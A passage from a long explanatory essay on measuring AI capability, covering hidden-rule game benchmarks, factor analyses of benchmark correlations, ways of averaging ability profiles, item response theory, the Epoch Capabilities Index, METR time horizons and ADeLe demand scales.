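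Gemini mostly had trouble finding the rules at all. When it succeeded, it was about as quick as people, averaging 46 moves to their 49 on levels that both beat. The researchers also rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini won all five in about as many moves as people, which suggests that much of those games' difficulty came from making sense of the grid.

### Exploring before acting

An agent needs to explore enough to avoid acting on a wrong idea, but without wasting moves. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between speed, defined as one divided by the number of moves, and depth, the average information gained per exploratory move. In May 2026 Liew, an independent researcher, built an agent around a tiny language model and ran it on five public ARC-AGI-3 games. It solved none without exploration, two with one exploratory move, one with three moves,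 and two with five.

These results are very weak evidence about how much exploration is best. The version without exploration was bound to score zero because its planner did not act without a hypothesis. The scores imply that every solved game got 132%, the maximum under the *ARC-AGI-3* paper's formula, and the agent solved one game immediately after a software error. Liew also says that trivial strategies can beat all 25 public games, ten of them with a single blind move. A one-move win in a game with several levels seems much more likely to come from a software fault than from a weakness in the game.

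*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides far better evidence for exploration. Schema is a harness in which the model writes its theory of an unknown world as a computer program. The harness replays every past move through the program and lists the results the program gets wrong. The model can then use the program to search for a plan or for a situation that would test something it is unsure about. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first result the program did not predict.

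In September 2026 Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public DiG-bench games, with and without Schema:

| Reasoning effort | Games won in the basic harness | Games won with Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

One of these games is much like Wason's number task. The player tries out strings of letters to see which ones follow a hidden rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. Across all the games at medium effort, Schema cut lives lost from 96 to 34.

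Most of the progress since the summer seems to come from the model, because Astra won 19 games at maximum effort without Schema. The other 49 games are private and weren't part of this test, but the public ones are probably not easier, because Gemini had won about the same share of public and private games.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema to see which mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on ten hard ARC-AGI-3 games. The full version scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with ordinary written notes lowered the score to 58.8%. The largest drop, to 52.4%, came from letting the agent continue after a failed prediction. In one game, it assumed it could reuse refuelling stations and made another 42 moves after the first sign that something was wrong.

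Schema also did well in a much larger world. MazeBench is a three-dimensional maze of 256 rooms containing 100 gems. In 36 hours, Astra with Schema collected 33 gems in about 28,000 moves. The top 50 human players collected a median of 29, after an average of 37 hours and 66,000 moves.

### What was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a much more ambitious test, which is to train an AI only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. At a summit in February 2026, he said that a system that could do this would be AGI, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026).

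This test is appealing because the system couldn't have read the answer, and the discovery is widely accepted as a great one. The system would also have to invent a hypothesis, which neither expected information gain (EIG) nor log loss measures.

A date limit is hard to enforce, however. Old books have modern introductions, scanned documents carry wrong dates, and a few stray sentences about curved spacetime would spoil the test. A model trained only on text from 1911 or earlier would also have far less training data than today's models. If it failed, testers couldn't easily tell whether it lacked ability or just data.

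Even a clean result would be a poor metric, because a single yes or no couldn't rank two systems that both failed, or show whether this year's system came closer than last year's. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so a system could fail and still have human-level intelligence. Success would be more impressive, but testers who already know the answer would have to write the prompts and decide which of the system's many ideas to take seriously.

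The training data would also reveal much of the question. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, along with a first estimate of how much the Sun bends starlight. A system trained on those papers would know which problem to work on, so the test would mostly not measure the ability to choose a problem, which was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

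A better version would test the same AI model on many discoveries. Testers could take the important discoveries of the next 20 years, from Bohr's model of the atom in 1913 to the expansion of the universe in 1929, and count how many the AI rediscovered. They could also let it request observations and give it the historical results, which would test how well it asks questions as well as how well it theorises. This would still be a test of rediscovery, but the score could rise gradually.

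### Has the gap closed?

In small worlds with a definite hidden rule, the gap between how well AI systems answer questions and how well they ask them has mostly closed. Astra, working without Schema, won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games at maximum effort. With written rules, it could have won at most two more, a tiny gap compared with the 51 games that separated Gemini's two results.

It is less clear whether models still underestimate how much information they lack. Most of the models in the MT-InfoSeek tests are now at least about a year old, and Astra's results on hidden rules are a reason to expect improvement. But working out hidden rules is a different skill from noticing that information is missing. Every DiG-bench player learns at the start that nobody will explain the rules, whereas a person who half-describes a problem usually doesn't warn the model that anything has been left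 out.

The gap looks widest in research. *EurekaBench* (October 2026) tests seven AI agents on problems from real science, such as how ice shelves flow, and compares them with human scientists. The agents run repeated experiments and propose a mechanism. Each proposal is scored on whether it respects known scientific constraints, predicts accurately, and yields insights that could guide further research.

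The agents now predict roughly as well as human scientists. The abstract of *EurekaBench* puts them ahead, while one of the paper's captions describes the strongest agents as only approaching human scientists. The agents scored substantially lower on insight, which *EurekaBench* attributes to a fixation on predictive accuracy. The size of that gap is less certain than a difference in prediction error would be, because someone has to judge what counts as an insight. But the result fits the simulated orbits, where the Keplerian model predicted better than the Newtonian one.

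## Is there one general ability to measure, or many?

Averaging the prediction and insight scores in *EurekaBench* would have hidden the gap between them, but reporting every skill separately would produce hundreds of numbers. How many scores are worth reporting depends partly on how strongly abilities correlate across AI systems, which several teams have studied using methods from psychology.

### What a general factor shows

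Factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. The analyst calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, then looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance (differences between test-takers). If one factor or component captures most of the variance, researchers call it a general factor.

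When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance across k tests is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, their first principal component explains 60% of the variance. It would still explain 20% if the tests were unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that in people, tests of mental ability typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.5, and a general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variance.

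A general factor doesn't show that a single ability causes the scores, because many overlapping abilities, as in Godfrey Thomson's theory, would produce the same pattern. Nor does it show how able the test-takers are, since dogs and deer have a general factor too. Gignac and Szodorai have proposed using "AGI" for the pattern of correlations instead of a level of ability, but on that usage a group of weak chatbots could have AGI, which isn't what most people are arguing about. Ilić and Gignac chose the broader term "artificial general ability" because people dispute whether language models have real intelligence.

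Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every test-taker lacks. If every model scores zero on a test of long-term memory, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with scores on any other test. A single general factor could therefore explain nearly all the variation in a set of models' scores even if the models all had the same large gap in ability.

### One factor or three?

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text. Together these explained 82% of the variance, though the statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, which is consistent with the finding that compression tests work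 only on base models.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591 models. Across 12 tests, they found one general factor that explained about 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The average correlation between tasks in the 2023 study was 0.56, so by the formula above a single component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues divided a similar pattern into three overlapping parts. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in which models researchers test and to benchmark sets that are too small and too similar.

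More recent studies have also found a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from a public comparison site. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had taken all five main tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the largest factor |
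|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | At least 58%, from the average correlation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% and finds up to three factors larger than chance would produce. The lowest recent figure, about half, comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a much more varied set of tests, including video and computer use. Krakauer's 90% comes from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. The share depends heavily on which tests are included, so the 90% figure doesn't show that AI is twice as general as people.

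Still, models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

### Why scores might rise together

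If someone tested children aged five to fifteen on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, the scores would correlate strongly because older children generally do better on all three. Shoe size would also correlate with the scores. Differences in model size and release date could likewise make AI models' scores on different tests correlate.

Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for model size. When Kearns built size into the statistical model as a separate influence on abilities, the dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

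Krakauer made a similar correction for release date by removing each test's trend over time. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the pattern exists only partly because newer models are better at everything.

Krakauer also argues, much less convincingly, that the general factor is breaking up as models specialise. The share fell to 64% in the latest period, but that figure rests on four models, and random numbers would often give a similar share with so few. Krakauer's other evidence is that most of the remaining correlations are negative once the general factor is removed, but this is nearly unavoidable. When a model's overall level is subtracted from its five scores, the remainders add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own level on some tests must be below it on others. That alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

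Shared training is a harder problem than size or date. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, use similar methods and try to improve on the same published benchmarks. If they all used about the same mixture of mathematics, code and prose, and differed mainly in the amount, every score would rise together even if learning mathematics never helped a model to code.

Epoch AI's post calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

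The post's small piece of evidence for the contingent world is a second component that Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't spread to everything else. But the component was only borderline significant, and those models are now old.

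An experiment would be more informative than more correlations. A company could train one copy of a model heavily on, say, contract law, leave a second copy alone, and see whether the first also got better at geometry. If it didn't, the general factor would be a result of how companies have chosen to train their models, and it could disappear if they chose differently. Epoch AI already publishes separate indexes for particular domains alongside its general one, which is sensible whatever the result.

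### Ten scores instead of one

A general factor among AI models also doesn't provide a scale for comparing them with people. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on puzzles that involve working out the missing item in a grid of patterns. People got about 81% right with picture patterns in an earlier study, but a pilot group of nine people got only 43 to 44% right when the patterns were strings of symbols. The models generally did better with symbols, so no single ranking of the puzzles by difficulty can be right for both people and models.

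Scores on the picture puzzles also had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, although the sample was tiny. So a factor that explains 75% of the variance in ten popular tests may be a poor predictor of scores on another test.

*A Definition of AGI* deals with this by scoring its ten domains separately. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test results, and each counts for a tenth of the total. Here are the scores as a share of the marks available in each domain:

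| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

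The table is more useful than the average because it shows that GPT-5 had caught up with educated adults in mathematics but had made no progress in storing new memories, which factor analysis would not have shown.

*A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out movement, touch and specialist job skills. It describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people judge by hand whether a system can do them. The definition will therefore outlast any one set of questions, but two teams could easily reach different scores. A theory of how abilities vary among people also may not be the right way to divide up a machine's abilities.

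Google DeepMind published a rival list in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Burnell, the lead author, also found the three factors in 2023.

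In their procedure, testers give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten scores, which are not combined into a total.

Measuring real people is a clear improvement on assuming what an educated adult can do, but the resulting profile is easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, most people probably have them too. If people's ten scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5 with each other, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten.

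The three profiles in the paper are invented examples, because good tests for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, didn't yet exist. The framework treats speed as a separate measurement. It leaves out tendencies, such as willingness to take risks, and has no faculty for creativity because people disagree about what counts as good creative work.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) has since tried to fill that last gap. It scored 83 models in six creative domains, and a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for the models' skill at letter-string analogies, a kind of reasoning puzzle. They conclude that creativity isn't just reasoning. That may be true, but one type of puzzle is a rough measure of general capability, so much of what remained could still be general capability that the puzzle didn't measure.

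### How to average a profile

Most people who see ten scores will want one number, and the choice of average can determine which system ranks first. Suppose one system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth, while another scores 60% in all ten. The first system has the higher arithmetic mean, 81% to 60%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of its ten scores) is zero, while the second system's is still 60%.

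Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets brilliance in one domain make up for complete failure in another. Fourati uses a formula that covers both kinds of mean and everything in between:

Mₚ = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is the score in each domain, and p sets how much strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's final score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

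| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over p | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point more than the original paper.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because its score for storing memories is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16% result depends on the number chosen. A number a thousand times smaller would cut the result to 8%.

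Fourati's score is also extremely sensitive to domain scores near zero. If a tester gave GPT-5's memory 1% instead of 0%, its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point, but its score under Fourati's method would jump from 24% to about 36%. Small judgements about a system's worst domain would therefore change the score more than large improvements elsewhere.

Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% in two versions, and takes this as support for the measure. This is very weak support, because the measure and ARC-AGI-2 score different things and there is no reason their percentages should match. When Fourati applied the same formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. The choice of tests probably matters at least as much as the choice of mean, and Fourati accepts that no such percentage means much unless the tests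 cover every essential ability.

The best value of p depends on how abilities work together. A profoundly deaf mathematician might score zero for hearing, and any rule that therefore gives them zero for general intelligence is absurd. But a person who can't form new memories usually needs help to get through the day, however well they reason. No single p can reflect the fact that a zero is far more serious in some domains than in others. To find out which gaps matter, researchers would have to see which ones stop systems from doing real work.

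### Measuring generality itself

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-Test, and his colleagues proposed arranging tasks by difficulty and plotting how often a system succeeds at each level. A general system succeeds at nearly every task up to some level and fails beyond it, while a specialist succeeds at some very hard tasks and fails at some easy ones.

For example, suppose two systems attempt tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. One solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder, while the other solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve 50% overall, but the first is more general, and its performance on a new task is much easier to predict.

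In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) present this metric as one divided by the spread of a system's successes across difficulty. Their formula makes the first system exactly twice as general as the second. But a system that solves everything up to 10 oddly counts as less general than one that stops at 5, because the first has a wider spread of successes, and a system that can do only trivial tasks gets the best score. A better formula would measure how sharply success drops off as difficulty rises, so clean cut-offs at 5 and at 10 would count as equally general. With either formula, testers would have to report a system's capability as a separate number.

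Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure generality instead of "intelligence". They say that people who test for intelligence usually assume that AI should do many kinds of task, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind the scores. Dhar and colleagues keep only the first assumption. Part of their evidence is that models' results on the ARC puzzles poorly predicted which models people preferred to use and how well those models did everyday language tasks.

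They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for all three sports, the second trains only for handball and badminton, and the third tries to build in "athletic intelligence". Only the first succeeds. But they assume what the story is meant to prove, that no general athletic ability could serve all three sports. Human athletes who are fit and well coordinated do have an advantage in most sports.

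Testers can measure how many things a system does well without deciding whether a single underlying ability explains its performance. Similarly, they can use a general factor to summarize test scores without treating it as their cause.

But dropping the word "intelligence" still leaves difficult choices. Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, each weighted by its probability, and someone has to choose those probabilities. Legg and Hutter had the same problem with their environments. Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average isn't enough, because two systems with the same average can fail at completely different tasks. That is a good reason to prefer the curve of success against difficulty to their first definition.

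To use the curve to judge how evenly a system succeeds, testers need a measure of difficulty that works across very different tasks. They have to be able to decide, for example, whether a hard picture puzzle is harder than an easy proof. Human difficulty can mislead, though it is the obvious choice, because the symbol puzzles that people found hard were relatively easy for the models. A system could look like an erratic specialist only because testers had ordered the tasks by how hard people find them.

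## How can different tests be put on one lasting scale?

A measure of difficulty that worked across very different tasks would also help when models become too good for a test to measure further progress. GPT-6.2 is so close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 that the next model can gain at most 1.5 points, however much better it is. To track progress beyond the life of one test, testers have to put scores from each test and its replacement on a common scale. They also have to know what conclusions the resulting scores support.

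### What a number lets you say

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the statements they support. Three of his types matter here.

| Scale | Example | You can say | You can't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Places in a race | Ana beat Ben | Ana beat Ben by more than Ben beat Cai |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Today's rise was twice yesterday's | 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C |
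| Ratio | Minutes, metres, kelvins | 40 minutes is twice 20 minutes | – |

The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale's zero is. 20 °C looks twice as hot as 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, and 68 isn't twice 50. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C. Ratios between temperature differences are the same in any of these units, so a rise of 20 °C is twice a rise of 10 °C in Fahrenheit too.

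"Twice as capable" has the same fault, because nobody knows what zero capability is. A system that scores 0% on one test may pass an easier one, so 0% doesn't mean zero capability. Perrier wants AI researchers to settle such matters by showing formally that the relations between the numbers match relations between the systems, partly because engineers' methods for calculating risk work only on variables whose scale type they know.

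### From right answers to ability

Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. In a common version, a test-taker with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The slope, a, sets how sharply success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. At a slope of 1, a test-taker two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one two units below succeeds 12% of the time. At a slope of 2, a test-taker two units above succeeds 98% of the time.

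A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predicted results fit the real ones as closely as possible, so nobody has to decide beforehand which items are hard.

The formula also shows why one system can score twice as high as another on one test but not on a different one. Suppose all the slopes are 1, and two systems score 80% and 40% on a test. Their abilities differ by 1.8 units, whichever test they take. On a test two units easier, they would score 97% and 83%, a ratio of 1.2. On a test two units harder, they would score 35% and 8%, a ratio of about 4.

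It does make sense to talk about doubling the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. If every item has a slope of 1, an extra 0.69 units of ability doubles the odds on all of them. But if slopes differ, the same increase might double the odds on one item and quadruple them on another. Few people who call a model twice as capable mean that its odds of success are doubled.

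### Joining an old test to a new one

Two tests can share a scale if some models have taken both. Here is an invented case with slopes of 1 and the old test's difficulty set at 0:

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | Not taken | 50% | 4 |

Y scored 88% on the old test, so its ability is two units above that test's difficulty. Y scored 12% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is two units above Y's ability, which puts it at 4. Z scored 50% on the new test, so Z's ability is also 4. Although X and Z have no test in common, we can now say that Z is four units ahead of X and would score about 98% on the old test.

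The link depends on Y being in the useful range of both tests. Near the top of a test, small differences in score turn into large differences in ability. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.7 units, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. A few errors in the answer key could ruin a link based on a saturated test, so testers have to run the old and new tests side by side before the old one saturates.

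### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models in this way. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, because those often aren't public. Otherwise the formula is the one above, with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

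The data don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. For example, if you add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions stay the same. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This makes ratios meaningless. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the original units, so GPT-5 looks 66% more capable. On the index they score 126 and 150, so GPT-5 looks 19% more capable.

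Differences between models' scores are more useful than the scores themselves. Ho and colleagues estimate that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though the GPT-3 estimate rests on few results. Many people nonetheless found GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4 had been. One explanation Ho and colleagues suggest is that there were many more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so people saw the improvement in smaller pieces.

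These are some of the values that Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
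| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training had improved by 6 points a year. If the best score continued on its trend, it would reach about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175. The data ends two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

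The last three models in the table are too close to rank with any confidence, and their scores also change over time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, from July, gives Opus 5 a score of 159 and Fable 5 a score of 161. By September both scores had risen and the gap had shrunk to about one point, although neither model had changed. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch AI refits the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks. This is reasonable, since an improved scale should correct old scores, but anyone quoting a score should give its date.

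The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions were the same. Conclusions about the direction of an effect are less sensitive to such choices. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, replaced the Epoch index with a rival index for the 55% of its papers where it could, and the results for its first two hypotheses kept the same sign.

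Claims about the speed of progress require an interval scale, on which differences can be compared. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated Anthropic in 2026 and found that scores on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the index is an interval scale only if we accept the shape of its curve. Stretching the top half of the scale and adjusting the curve to match would leave the predicted test scores unchanged but make recent progress look faster.

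Ho and colleagues tried a different shape, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well. They also used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. It usually did within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further.

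### Minutes of human work

METR's other scale is easier to understand than index points because it uses a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took to complete it. For each model, it fits the same kind of curve as item response theory, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

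GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve relating task length to success rate, which gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, so GPT-5 might have finished a two-hour task in ten minutes.

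METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a horizon starting at GPT-5's level in August 2025 would reach roughly 30 hours by November 2026. This extrapolation is not an estimate for any model, but it shows how quickly a set of tasks can become too short to test new models.

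Time horizons, like scores on a saturated test, become unreliable when a model completes nearly all of the hardest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a set are 20 that take people 16 hours each, and a new model's curve is as steep as GPT-5's. If the model completes 18 of the 20, its horizon is about 240 hours. If it completes 19, its horizon is about 590 hours. Completing one more task more than doubles the estimate, and both estimates are far longer than any task in the set.

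In November 2026 METR extended the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their update includes much longer tasks, and METR estimated how long people would need for them. This is cheaper than paying experts to work for weeks, but the measured horizon depends directly on the estimates. If the long tasks would actually take people twice as long as METR thinks, the horizon should also be about twice as long, a difference equal to four months of progress.

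The update also includes work that depends on judgement, where models did much worse. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation and repairing a program might each take a person two days, so human time alone can't explain why a model can repair the program but not design a useful evaluation.

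Even within software, equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. That was close to true for most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, human time made almost no difference to difficulty. Improving a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model with twice the horizon isn't twice as capable, even though minutes are a ratio scale for task length.

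The index and the time horizon show broadly the same history. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before comparing them, because steady doubling then becomes a straight line. Both lines got steeper in 2024. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the index's growth rate nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year to about 15, while the time horizon's rose by 40%. Together, the two scales are much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that its pace doubled.

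### Rating what each item demands

ADeLe, a framework that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, rates test items on 18 scales. Some scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of different fields, and others cover how unusual an item is or how much work it takes. A language model rates each item from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, using written descriptions of the levels and without being given any AI's answers.

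In one question from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds, students calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that links step length to steps per minute. Testers might rate this question's demands as 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for modelling minds. Once they know how a system's success falls as each demand rises, they can use the ratings of a new question to predict whether the system will get it right.

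The 18 scales distinguish items that the index would treat alike. A model might fail one question because it is long and another because it needs obscure chemistry, and an average score would not show the difference. Human time is also used here, but only in one of the scales, "volume", which follows the logarithm of the time a competent person needs.

The weakness is that a 3 for attention may not be as hard as a 3 for knowledge, because people wrote the descriptions for each scale separately. A profile with equal numbers may therefore be uneven.

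### One person in ten, one in a hundred

In 2026 Romero and colleagues proposed to make the 18 scales comparable by tying them to the whole world's population. If a fraction p of all people would succeed on an item, its level is:

L = −log_B(p)

About one person in B to the power L succeeds on an item at level L. If B is 10, everyone gets a level 0 item right, one person in 10 gets a level 1 item right, and one in 100 gets a level 2 item right. At level 5 it is one in 100,000, or about 80,000 people worldwide. At level 10 the expected number of people who succeed is below one, so the scale can't directly anchor abilities that no human has.

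Romero and colleagues call this a ratio scale. In a limited sense it is, because level 0 means that everyone succeeds and changing B multiplies every level by the same number. But they also use a second formula, log_B(√B/p), that puts every item half a level higher. When B is 10, an item that one person in ten can do is at level 1 under the first formula and level 1.5 under the second. The second formula puts universal success at 0.5, so it has no true zero and ratios between its levels are meaningless.

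The original ADeLe scales assumed a base of about 10 throughout. To check this, Romero and colleagues took items on which the scale in question had the highest rating, or tied for it. They averaged the estimated human difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line through the averages. These are the bases they found:

| Demand | Estimated base | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 0.65 |
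| Attention | 17 | 0.86 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 0.98 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 0.67 |

An extra level of attention makes success 17 times rarer, while an extra level of comprehension barely affects it. For modelling other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a shortage of hard items. The general conclusion that one base doesn't suit all the scales seems reliable, but the individual bases seem unreliable because each line has at most five points.

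The fitted line also has a starting point, and using the rule "one in B to the power L" without it could give badly wrong estimates. The line for spatial reasoning starts high, so the full equation gives about one person in 90 succeeding at level 5, or one in 280 under the other formula for levels. The base of 1.3 alone would suggest about one in three.

A larger problem is that nobody has tested the world's population. Romero and colleagues had five sets of human results, mostly from schoolchildren, volunteers and people in rich countries. For each item, they told language models who had taken it and what share had got it right, then asked the models to estimate what share of all living people would get it right. For the item about Bernard's walking speed, the models started from a 19% success rate among the PISA students.

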